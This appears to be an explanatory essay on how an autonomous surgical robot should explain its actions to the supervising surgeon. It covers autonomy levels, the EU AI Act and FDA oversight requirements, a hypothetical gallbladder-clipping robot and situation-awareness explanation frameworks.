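# How an autonomous surgical robot should explain its actions to the supervising surgeon

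## What a surgeon supervises when a robot acts on its own

A surgical robot is a machine with motorised arms that hold instruments, and usually a camera, in or against a patient's body. In most robotic operations, the arms do not move on their own. The surgeon teleoperates them, sitting at a console near the operating table, watching the camera picture and moving a pair of hand controls whose movements the instruments copy. The da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, works this way. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) report in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that it was used in about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025.

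Surgeons have little need to ask why an instrument moved when they are teleoperating it, but the question arises once a robot makes movements that nobody's hands have commanded. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes the stages between teleoperation and full autonomy. Under shared control, the surgeon and robot move the same instrument. With the Steady Hand robot from Johns Hopkins University, for example, an eye surgeon guides the tool while the robot resists tremor. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out the motions while the surgeon gives high-level commands and watches. The paper's example is CyberKnife, which computes a plan for aiming radiation at a tumour. The surgeon adjusts the plan beforehand and oversees the treatment.

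Under supervised autonomy, a surgical robot chooses and makes its own movements within a task, such as cutting or clipping, while a supervising surgeon watches. The surgeon can stop the robot or take over from it, and is responsible for the result.

### The levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed the scale that most of the field now uses. It has six levels.

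| Level | What the robot does | Example | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing; there may be no robot at all | Hand-held keyhole instruments | Makes every movement |
| 1, robot assistance | Transmits, steadies or limits the surgeon's movements | da Vinci | Controls the instruments continuously |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one set task on instruction | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet | Settles the treatment map, starts the task and watches |
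| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for this patient and carries it out | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants | Reviews the plan, then watches the monitor and the cutting tool |
| 4, high autonomy | Plans and performs a series of tasks, revising the plan as it goes | None in clinical use; a robot that removed a tumour and replanned after each cut without asking would be one | Oversees the whole |
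| 5, full autonomy | Performs the entire operation | None | Has no part in the operation |

The step from level 1 to level 2 changes the surgeon's job most, because the surgeon no longer holds the instrument. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes this difference in dental implant robots. With a level 1 system, the dentist holds the drill while the arm guides it and keeps it within bounds. With a level 2 system, the arm drills the bone itself, following the plan, and the dentist supervises throughout.

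People who use the scale do not always agree on where a machine belongs. Some reviewers put teleoperated robots at level 0 because these robots make no decisions, whereas *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* reserves level 0 for manual tools. The disagreement is greater near the top of the scale. *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, since the machine removes tissue in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set it up. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* requires more for that level. The robot must interpret what it senses during the operation, form a plan of several actions and adjust it. A laser following preset parameters does not obviously do that, so a lower level seems to fit it better. Because reviewers classify machines differently, a machine's level is only a rough guide to its autonomy.

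A finer division of autonomy is more useful for discussing explanation. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) follows an international technical report in splitting autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. It favours a design in which the surgeon selects the tasks and the robot selects only small movements within limits the surgeon has approved. A surgeon who selected the task already knows part of the reason for what follows, but still has to get from the robot the reasoning behind whichever functions it performs.

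### Hospitals and laboratories in late 2026

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) provides the best count of robots in clinical use. The researchers reviewed 37,981 database records from the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covering clearances from 2015 to 2023, and found 49 distinct surgical robots. Of these, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3, and none was higher. The three at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data with their clearance, including all three at level 3.

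The count is three years old and omits robots the FDA has cleared since then, but it is still the one people use. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, relies on it and reports no level 4 or 5 device in clinical use. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that robots with artificial intelligence still mainly aid clinicians and have not fundamentally changed practice.

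Bone was an early target for autonomous robots because, as Yip and Das point out, it is stiff, so a plan made from yesterday's scan still fits today. Soft organs stretch, slide and change shape as soon as someone cuts them. Robots that work on soft tissue by themselves are therefore mostly laboratory machines, although some have operated on living animals. After a surgeon approved the plan, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed together the cut ends of intestine in four pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that its stitches were more consistent in spacing and size than those of expert surgeons in the same setting.

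The rabbit experiments of Yee and colleagues went further in one respect, because a learned policy controlled the robot as it burned through tissue with an electric current. A learned policy is a neural network, trained on examples, that turns camera images and other inputs into robot movements. Surgeons first recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits with ordinary instruments. The robot then tried to remove the appendix from four others. It succeeded in three, taking 34, 17 and 15 seconds from the first approach to the final cut, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot at the hand-over, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

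The trial was small, with four animals on a single day, but the surgeon's role in it matters more for supervision. The surgeon could take back control at any moment and had to indicate the current phase of the operation to the robot by keypress. The robot could carry out the steps of an appendectomy but could not reliably identify the current phase itself. Its video-based estimate matched the surgeon's input at only 24.6% of the control steps.

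### One cycle of the robot's work

Asking a robot to explain its actions requires knowing what happens inside it between movements. A cognitive architecture is the way a robot's perception, memory, goals, planning, action and monitoring are organised. These parts and the connections between them stay fixed, while their contents change from patient to patient and from second to second.

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built to cut a tumour out of a kidney together with a 6 mm layer of healthy tissue. The robot, whose design the paper calls an autonomy stack, stores the patient's anatomy from a scan taken before the operation.

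The robot first perceives the kidney through a depth camera, which records the exposed surface as a cloud of points. These points show only the surface, and after the first cuts the layer of healthy tissue hides the tumour altogether, so the robot has to interpret them. A neural network trained on simulated cuts and deformations infers from the visible surface where the tumour, the surrounding layer and the rest of the kidney lie in three dimensions. The planning software then chooses where to cut and how to pull the tissue aside, and a human checks each updated plan. The robot acts by cutting with one arm and holding the tissue back with a vacuum gripper on the other. It then takes a new picture and infers the anatomy again, so that the next plan starts from the kidney's actual state after the last cut.

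In eight gel kidneys modelled on patients' scans, the robot made 77 cuts and removed all eight tumours without cutting into them. The healthy layer around each tumour differed from the intended thickness by 1.61 mm on average. The gel kidneys were exposed, with no other organs in the way, so the task was much easier than keyhole surgery in a living body.

Interpretation is hard to supervise because the robot can misread the scene and still move normally. If the network places the tumour a few millimetres too far to the left, the planner will draw a sensible line around the wrong spot and the arm will follow it precisely. Kilmer and colleagues note that a cut into a tumour often goes unnoticed until the pathologist reports hours or days later. Such an error is plausible because soft tissue is hard to locate. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Penza, Koskinopoulou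 and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which current methods of fitting a rigid organ model to the camera view did well while the organ kept its shape but lost accuracy once it deformed substantially.

Some robots have no such separable steps. The policy in the rabbit experiments is a single network that converts the camera image and instrument position into movement, and it produces no written plan for a person to inspect.

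### What the surgeon has to grasp

A supervisor needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026) calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. A surgeon watching the kidney robot perceives that the gripper has lifted the left edge of the tissue, and comprehends that the robot did this to reach the underside of the tumour. The surgeon then projects that the next cut will run beneath the tumour from left to right and stop short of a particular vessel.

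The levels build on one another, and a camera picture mostly helps with the first. A surgeon who operates by hand reaches the other two with almost no effort, because the intention and the next move are the surgeon's own. A supervising surgeon has to infer the robot's intention and next move, and the console may be of limited help. Marano and colleagues, who write about robots under the surgeon's direct control, observe that immersion in the console picture can sharpen the view of the operating field while weakening cues from the rest of the room.

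*Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers have put great effort into making robots more capable and autonomous, but comparatively little into how surgeons can check, monitor and correct them, even though the surgeon keeps full legal and ethical responsibility. The review groups existing tools by whether they help the surgeon check what the robot senses, what it works out or what it does, and finds gaps in all three groups.

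Cho and colleagues give the example of a robot that drills into a spine. Its software must first match X-ray images to a three-dimensional scan, and a mismatch sends the drill to the wrong place. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who looked at visualisations of the match could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to be relied on. An automatic check by another team failed in over 6% of cases, even in the narrow application it was designed for. Cho and colleagues found mostly concepts and few working systems for software that explains its recommendations to surgeons.

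Their review is short and covers only bone and brain surgery, and they base the imbalance they report on their reading of the literature, not a count of papers. There is no strong reason to expect soft-tissue surgery to be better off, and the problem may be worse there. In the systems they reviewed, a surgeon usually has to turn the software's suggestion into a robot command, which gives the surgeon a moment to look at it. Under supervised autonomy, the surgeon no longer has that moment unless the designers build it in.

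### A robot at the gallbladder

A hypothetical robot performs the central step of a gallbladder removal. No hospital uses a robot like this, but the operation is one of the most common in surgery and has real dangers.

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to close the cystic duct and artery with small clips, then cut through both.

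The main bile duct lies close to the cystic duct. Fat and scar tissue may cover the whole area, the layout varies from person to person, and pulling on the gallbladder can line up the two ducts so that they look like one tube. Surgeons sometimes clip and cut the main duct because they mistake it for the cystic duct. Bile then leaks into the abdomen or backs up in the liver, and the patient may develop jaundice and severe infection. Repair usually requires a second, much larger operation to join a loop of intestine to what remains of the duct, and the join can narrow years later. A cut cannot be undone. Someone who notices a misplaced clip in time can remove it, but the clip may already have damaged the duct.

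The usual protection is the critical view of safety, a set of three conditions that surgeons should meet before they clip or cut anything:

- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the bile duct coming down from the liver, and the liver's lower edge.
- The surgeon has freed the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the liver surface behind it is visible.
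- Two structures, and only two, run into the gallbladder.

If all three conditions hold, the two structures should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. If the surgeon cannot get this view, the safe course is to stop and do something else, such as X-ray the ducts or remove only part of the gallbladder.

In the constructed case, a surgeon has made the incisions, done the dissection and handed over to the robot, which has a camera, a grasper, a clip applier and scissors. The robot identifies the duct and the artery, judges whether the critical view is present, and chooses where each clip should go. It places two clips on the side of the duct that stays in the body and one on the gallbladder side, cuts between the pair and the single clip, and then does the same with the artery. The surgeon sees the same camera picture at the console and can stop the robot or take over at any moment. This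 is level 3 on the six-level scale because the robot makes its own plan for the patient and the surgeon supervises.

Each part of this has some counterpart in real work. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) notes in its survey of current systems that SRT-H, a robot controlled by a learned policy, has clipped and cut these structures on pig gallbladders outside the body. Yee and colleagues mention another group whose robot placed clips in live animals as one of three assistive tasks. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes a surgeon using a teleoperated humanoid robot to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The team clipped the duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments because no clip applier fitted the robot.

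The feared error has also occurred, so far in simulation. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested a version of the SRT-H policy in a simulator that generates video of what the robot's movements would do. The failures included missing the duct with the scissors and cutting the wrong tube. Anyone watching the screen can see a miss, but a clean cut through the wrong tube looks much like a correct cut until it is over.

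## Who requires that the surgeon can understand the robot

If the gallbladder robot clips the main bile duct, the patient and the hospital will expect the surgeon to explain what happened. *The Bot is Up!* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026), by a surgeon and a bioethicist, holds that ultimate accountability stays with the surgeon, who must be able to control, override or stop the robot at all times.

If surgeons are held accountable for what the robot does, it should explain its actions to them, because it is unfair to hold people to account for something they had no chance to prevent. A stop button lets the surgeon prevent a wrong clip, but only if the surgeon knows when to press it. To decide before the jaws close, the surgeon needs to know which tube the robot has identified as the cystic duct, how certain that identification is, and what movement comes next.

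The argument gets stronger as robots do more. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, point out that as autonomy increases, the surgeon does less hands-on work and more oversight. Jones and Bramstedt illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case in which a robot misses a treatable tumour beside the operating site while no surgeon is following closely. They also consider a robot that detects the tumour but has no clear course of action, and they want developers to enable it to report that uncertainty to the surgeon. Their framework is ethical, though, and its transparency requirements mostly concern labels, training materials and consent forms. It supports the requirement that the surgeon can understand the robot, but doesn't specify what the surgeon should be told during the operation.

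### Whether proven reliability would be enough

Surgeons already use equipment they cannot explain, and this is accepted. Few could describe how an electrosurgical generator adjusts its current as tissue dries out. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about diagnostic software in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. On this view, a robot that has clipped the correct duct in thousands of patients is acceptable to use. Demanding explanations might even do harm if it led engineers to choose a controller that was easier to explain but less accurate.

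London's argument holds for mechanisms, so a surgeon does not need to follow the arithmetic inside a neural network. But a surgeon using an electrosurgical generator decides where to put the tip and when to press the pedal, and so knows the reason for the burn without knowing the physics. The gallbladder robot chooses the tube itself, so the surgeon needs to know why it chose that one.

Reliability also describes performance over many operations, whereas the surgeon is watching one patient. If the robot picks the right tube 995 times in 1,000, that may be a good reason to use it, but the figure doesn't help the surgeon spot the other five cases, which is the supervisor's job.

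No one has such a record yet. A commonly quoted rate of serious bile duct injury when surgeons operate is about three in 1,000 operations. If a series of *n* operations contains no injuries, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 3/*n*. The robot would therefore need about 1,000 consecutive operations without an injury before its makers could claim, at that level of confidence, that it was no worse than surgeons. After a major software change, that count might no longer apply.

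A robot might one day be reliable enough at some narrow task that the surgeon need not understand how the robot does it. The surgeon should then be responsible only for the decision to use the robot, not for how it performs the task, because it makes little sense to hold surgeons fully responsible for something they need not understand.

### Dividing the responsibility

Rudzicz and Saqur (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, place responsibility for a machine's behaviour on its designers and developers when it performs defined tasks that a surgeon starts and controls. This differs from Jones and Bramstedt's position but does not fully contradict it, since a designer can be responsible for how the robot behaves and a surgeon for letting it continue. Neither paper precisely separates these two responsibilities.

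*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) proposes "Robo-Terms", standard clauses that hospitals and manufacturers could use to divide responsibility. They are modelled on the Incoterms of international trade, which fix the point at which risk passes from seller to buyer. For the gallbladder robot, such terms might make the manufacturer responsible for identifying the duct, the hospital for maintenance and training, and the surgeon for allowing the clip. The paper also proposes a standard system for reporting adverse events and a Robot Impact Assessment, which would help developers meet a framework for training robot operators.

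The robot would still need to explain its actions if responsibility were divided. The surgeon could be held responsible for allowing the clip only if they had information to judge it by. After an injury, someone would also have to determine whether the robot had misidentified the duct or the surgeon had overlooked a warning.

### The European Union's AI Act

The most explicit legal requirement is in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain listed European laws and needs an independent assessment before sale. The Medical Devices Regulation is one of the listed laws, and a robot that clips and cuts inside the abdomen would need the assessment.

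The European Commission's text of *Article 13*, on transparency, requires the maker to design the system so that "deployers" can interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, which in surgery will usually be the hospital. The maker must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risk, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The maker must therefore describe any explaining functions the robot has, but this clause does not seem to require the maker to build them. The general duty of transparency may require some, but it does not specify their type or degree.

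*Article 14* is more directly relevant to the surgeon. The European Commission's text lists five things that the maker must enable the overseeing person to do. The right-hand column below applies them to the constructed case.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could involve at the gallbladder |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the robot's training included few badly inflamed gallbladders, and noticing that this patient has one |
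| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine does without enough checking | Watching the fifty-first clip as closely as the first |
| Interpret the output correctly | Telling whether an outline on the screen marks the cystic duct or the place for the next clip |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Clipping by hand, or removing a misplaced clip; nobody can reverse a cut |
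| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting the scissors open and clear of the duct, not half closed on it |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that high-risk systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms to help the overseer decide if, when and how to intervene. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring explanations during an operation, but recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and create no duties.

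The AI Act requires the maker only to enable the surgeon to remain aware of automation bias, not to resist it. A surgeon who has read a warning in the training manual is aware of the bias in some sense, but may still fail to notice that a clip is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this wording.

### When the European duties begin

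Neither article yet binds the maker of a surgical robot. Both were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

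If a maker has sold even one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2029 to which Article 14 does not apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and these may include the robots in some public hospitals.

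The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. Software that only assists the user does not perform a safety function, although a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. The maker of a separately sold explanation display might call it user assistance, but an error in the display could injure a patient if surgeons relied on it to decide when to stop the robot.

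The duties themselves could also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must adopt legal acts specifying where makers may skip particular requirements, including those of Articles 13 and 14, because product law already gives equal protection. Those acts must not lower the overall level of protection.

Articles 13 and 14 may never apply in their present form to surgical robots, because a larger change is pending. In July the Omnibus moved machinery to a second list in the AI Act. Products on that list are largely exempt from the Act's direct requirements and receive equivalent ones through their own sector's law. MedTech Europe, the trade association of device makers, reports that the European Parliament wanted a similar route for medical technology, but that the member states preferred to keep both sets of duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European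 Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise both device law and the AI Act's list. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it would make the device rules the primary framework. The Council of the European Union (2026) reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

Until then, the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 is the binding European text. It requires makers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, and to consider the knowledge, training and working conditions of the device's users. A maker could hardly meet that duty with a robot whose behaviour confused surgeons, but the regulation does not mention explaining autonomous actions.

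### The United States

American device law has no counterpart to Article 14, and its binding rules are general. Federal labelling regulations require a prescription device to carry the information practitioners need to use it safely, including hazards and precautions. The quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. They require manufacturers to treat usability as a design requirement and to validate the finished design.

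The FDA addresses artificial intelligence mainly through guidance. In June 2024, it joined the Canadian and British regulators in publishing guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The words "when available" leave the same gap as "where applicable" in the AI Act. The principles go further on timing, since they suggest giving users information when they need it, such as a warning at a high-risk step.

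The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software sets out what manufacturers should submit for review. It recommends that they plan for transparency from the start of design, describe the user interface and how the model works, and provide evidence that users can find and understand the important information. Another FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers updates that manufacturers plan in advance. It recommends telling users that these updates may change the device's performance, which matters to surgeons because an update could make their knowledge of the robot's limits out of date.

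FDA guidance is not legally binding. Manufacturers may comply with the law in other ways, but most follow the guidance because FDA reviewers use it.

### The technical standards

Three documents from standards bodies are relevant, and none is binding by itself. In 2017 the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC TR 60601-4-1, which covers medical equipment with a degree of autonomy. It helps manufacturers assess how far a machine performs each of the four functions of autonomy, from generating options to monitoring the result. It is a technical report (TR), so it offers guidance and contains no requirements.

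The 2019 standard IEC 80601-2-77 sets requirements for the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Basic safety means protection from physical hazards, and essential performance means the functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. The standard is not about explaining the robot's choices.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, addresses explanation most directly. It sets levels of transparency for several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels involve manuals and interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done. Level 4 adds answers about what it would do in a given situation, and level 5 provides a continuous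 explanation adapted to the user's needs. The standard covers autonomous systems in general, so it does not specify which level a surgeon needs when a robot is about to clip a duct.

Standards gain legal force indirectly. European Union law presumes that a manufacturer meets a legal requirement if it follows a corresponding harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published for this purpose. In the United States, a manufacturer can support its submission to the FDA by declaring conformity with a standard that the agency recognises. Both routes are voluntary, but a surgical robot maker that ignored the main safety standards would have to justify that decision at length.

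### What the texts leave open

None of these documents sets a time limit in seconds for an explanation. The FDA's principles recommend good timing, and IEEE 7001 uses the word "immediate". An immediate explanation of the robot's latest action could still arrive just after the cut. Articles 13 and 14 also do not explicitly require an explanation to give the actual cause of a movement rather than just a plausible one.

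They are just as vague about how to show that the surgeon has understood. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. This takes little effort, but a hospital could pass with surgeons who never catch an error. Alternatively, researchers could have people oversee the system and measure whether they notice faulty outputs and intervene correctly. This would test their ability to oversee the system directly, but it takes time and expertise, the results may not apply in another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

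Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. When they wrote, European and international bodies were still drafting the relevant standards, and the Omnibus cites the continuing delay. They warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a manufacturer could defend whatever it had built as the best possible option.

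## Listing the questions the robot must be able to answer

A list of questions the robot must answer is more useful to engineers and inspectors than a requirement that the surgeon "understand" the robot, which is too vague to design for or check. For example, if the robot must tell the surgeon which tube it is about to clip, an engineer can work out what data it needs, and an inspector can ask surgeons to identify the tube and count how many are right.

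Human-factors researchers start from the person's job and work out what data it requires. Starting from what the robot's software already stores would probably produce a screen full of whatever was easy to log. Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* ("SA" stands for situation awareness) describes a method for working from the job, called goal-directed task analysis. The analyst writes down the goals a person must achieve to do the job, then the decisions those goals involve, and then the information each decision requires.

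*Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Identify Critical Decisions in the Laparoscopic Environment* does something similar for keyhole surgery. It tabulates the key decisions before, during and after an operation, such as when to cut tissue and when to convert to open surgery. For each decision, it lists the cues surgeons rely on, their strategies and the pitfalls for novices. The tables describe a surgeon who is operating, whereas a surgeon supervising a robot makes fewer decisions but depends on the robot for many of the cues.

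### What each decision requires

The surgeon watching the gallbladder robot can let it continue, slow it down, correct it, stop it or take over.

The surgeon's most common decision is to let the robot continue, and it is also the easiest to make without noticing. It depends mostly on whether the robot has identified the right tube. *The FIX Benchmark* (2024), which tests whether the features an AI model uses match those that experts use, cites an analysis attributing 97% of bile duct injuries to surgeons misperceiving what they saw. A robot that relies on a camera could make the same mistake, so the surgeon needs to know which tube the robot has labelled as the cystic duct and what visible evidence supports the label.

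Slowing the robot down is worthwhile only if the extra time would help, so the surgeon needs to know what the robot is unsure of and whether another look would settle it. Turning the gallbladder might help if fat hides the back of the artery, but looking for longer will not help if scar tissue has fused the two ducts.

To correct the robot, the surgeon has to know which part of its reasoning is wrong. Moving the clip can correct a poor position on the right duct, but if the robot has identified the wrong duct, the clip has to go on a different one. If the robot's answer doesn't separate its identification of the duct from its choice of clip position, the surgeon can't tell which mistake it has made.

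To stop the robot safely, the surgeon needs to know what movement comes next, when it becomes irreversible, and where the instruments will come to rest. To take over, the surgeon also needs to know what the robot has done so far. A surgeon who takes the controls while the grasper is pulling on the gallbladder should know about the pulling before releasing the grasper, and about any clip that may not have closed fully.

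The list also depends on how much work each answer covers. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) gives criteria for dividing an autonomous system's work into units that people can follow. A unit should have a clear purpose, people should be able to trace how it gets from inputs to result without knowing the internal mechanism, and it should be neither too large nor too small. In the paper's railway control examples, "select the best rerouting strategy" combines too many trade-offs, while finding the trains that a particular disruption affects is a good unit. In gallbladder surgery, "secure the duct" is too large because it hides the choice of which tube to secure. "Close the jaws by two millimetres" is too small for a surgeon to agree or disagree with. "Place the second clip on the duct, on the side that stays in the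 body" seems about right.

Dettling and colleagues doubt that explanations are the main remedy, though. They argue that supervising an autonomous AI normally exceeds what people can do, partly because watching is passive, and that explanations don't change this passivity. They would rather have a person direct many small autonomous units. They have not yet built or tested such a system, so this is still an argument about job design. It does affect the list, because every choice the designers leave to the surgeon removes a question. If the surgeon marks the cystic duct on the screen before the robot starts, the surgeon doesn't need to ask why the robot chose that tube, only whether it is still following it.

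### Three schemes for checking the list

A list that starts from decisions can still have gaps, and published schemes help to find them. Of these, *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) stays closest to the person's needs. It turns the three levels of situation awareness into three levels of explanation. For perception, the system explains what it did, is doing or has decided. For comprehension, it explains why, and how the action serves its goals. For projection, it explains what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for a different outcome.

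SAFE-AI covers only the content of an explanation, so the gallbladder robot could deliver the same answer as speech, text or an outline on the screen. Sanneman and Shah add two conditions that a list of questions tends to leave out. The amount and frequency of information must fit what the person can process. Explanations should also bring trust into line with how well the system performs, so a good explanation will sometimes lower the surgeon's trust.

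The situation awareness-based agent transparency model is older and comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, which was developing robots to work alongside soldiers. Chen, Procci and colleagues designed it to help an operator decide whether to intervene, a decision the supervising surgeon also faces (*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, 2014). At level 1, the display shows the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints on its plan. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the prediction.

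Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, come from research on automated planning. They define explainable agency as an agent's general ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them, and they require four abilities of an agent that has it:

- It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives, the reasons for its choice and what it expected from each option.
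- It can report the actions it carried out, in more or less detail, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted.
- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

| | SAFE-AI | Agent transparency model | Explainable agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | What the system did, is doing or decided | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Actions carried out, at the level of detail the listener needs |
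| Why | Reasons for the action and how it serves the goals | Reasoning and constraints | Alternatives considered and reasons for the choice |
| What next | Next action, or what would lead to a different one | Predicted outcome, likelihood of success and uncertainty | Expected result of each option |
| Main use | Working out what a particular person needs to know | Deciding whether to intervene | Questioning the agent after a mission |

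All three schemes cover what the robot is doing, why, and what comes next. The agreement between SAFE-AI and the transparency model is weak evidence that these are the right categories, because both are built on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and the later one draws on the earlier. The overlap with Langley and colleagues is stronger evidence, because they arrived at much the same content through work on planning, without using Endsley's levels.

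Some of the differences hardly matter to a designer because they don't change the information the surgeon gets. For example, Chen and colleagues place the machine's goals under "what", while Sanneman and Shah place them under "why" because a goal can explain an action.

A more important disagreement is over whether the surgeon always needs the robot's reasons. Sanneman and Shah hold that people need all three levels to support their decisions. Chen and colleagues treat the levels of their model as separable, so an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. Their view seems right for gallbladder surgery as long as the surgeon can see the reason directly. When the critical view of safety is clear on the screen, an experienced surgeon can judge the robot's choice of tube from an outline around it. If blood or fat hides part of the view, the surgeon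 also needs to know what the robot relied on.

Each scheme also adds something the gallbladder list would otherwise miss. The transparency model explicitly includes uncertainty, which the four abilities do not mention. Langley and colleagues make departures from the plan a separate requirement, which would cover the robot replacing a clip that slipped. They also require familiar terms, which rules out an answer such as "region 3 selected" when the surgeon needs to hear "cystic duct".

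*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revises the transparency model so that information passes both ways between person and machine. A person who learns which constraints a plan rests on may know that one of them is unimportant and tell the machine to ignore it. The surgeon needs this two-way exchange to correct the robot. If the robot is steering around a band of tissue it has labelled an artery, and the surgeon recognises it as scar, the explanation is of little use unless the robot can accept the new label and plan again.

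### Answering during the operation

Langley and colleagues give the example of a military robot that carries out a mission with little or no interaction and then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They consider this harder than explaining single choices as they arise, because the robot has to account for a long stretch of activity. Explaining actions during surgery is difficult for other reasons.

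The surgeon's most useful questions are about a clip that the robot has not placed yet. Unlike in a debriefing, where everyone knows how the mission ended, nobody can know yet which of the robot's beliefs will turn out to be wrong. The robot must therefore state in advance what it expects to happen and what it is unsure about.

A supervisor in a debriefing can also begin with a summary and ask for more detail. A surgeon may have time for only one answer, and has to take it in while watching the instruments, so that answer must contain whatever affects the decision. The surgeon also may not know that there is something to ask. After a failed mission, the supervisor knows to ask about the failure, but a surgeon has no reason to question a robot that is approaching the wrong duct with no sign of trouble, so the robot must provide some answers without being asked.

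Langley and colleagues also want an agent to suggest, on request, courses of action that look better in hindsight. During the operation, the equivalent is for the robot to name the options still open, such as X-raying the ducts. Suggestions made in hindsight become useful if the patient is injured and the hospital investigates. A memory of past decisions, one of the paper's three architectural elements, would support both kinds of suggestion.

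### What surgeons have asked for

Hardly any surgeons have supervised an autonomous robot, so there is little direct evidence about what they want it to explain. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of autonomous surgical assistants, found four studies that identify communication between surgeon and robot as a challenge. The review calls explicit communication promising, but notes that operating-room noise interferes with it and that it can miss the non-verbal cues surgeons use without thinking. Most of what surgeons have said on this concerns software that advises them while they operate by hand or by teleoperation.

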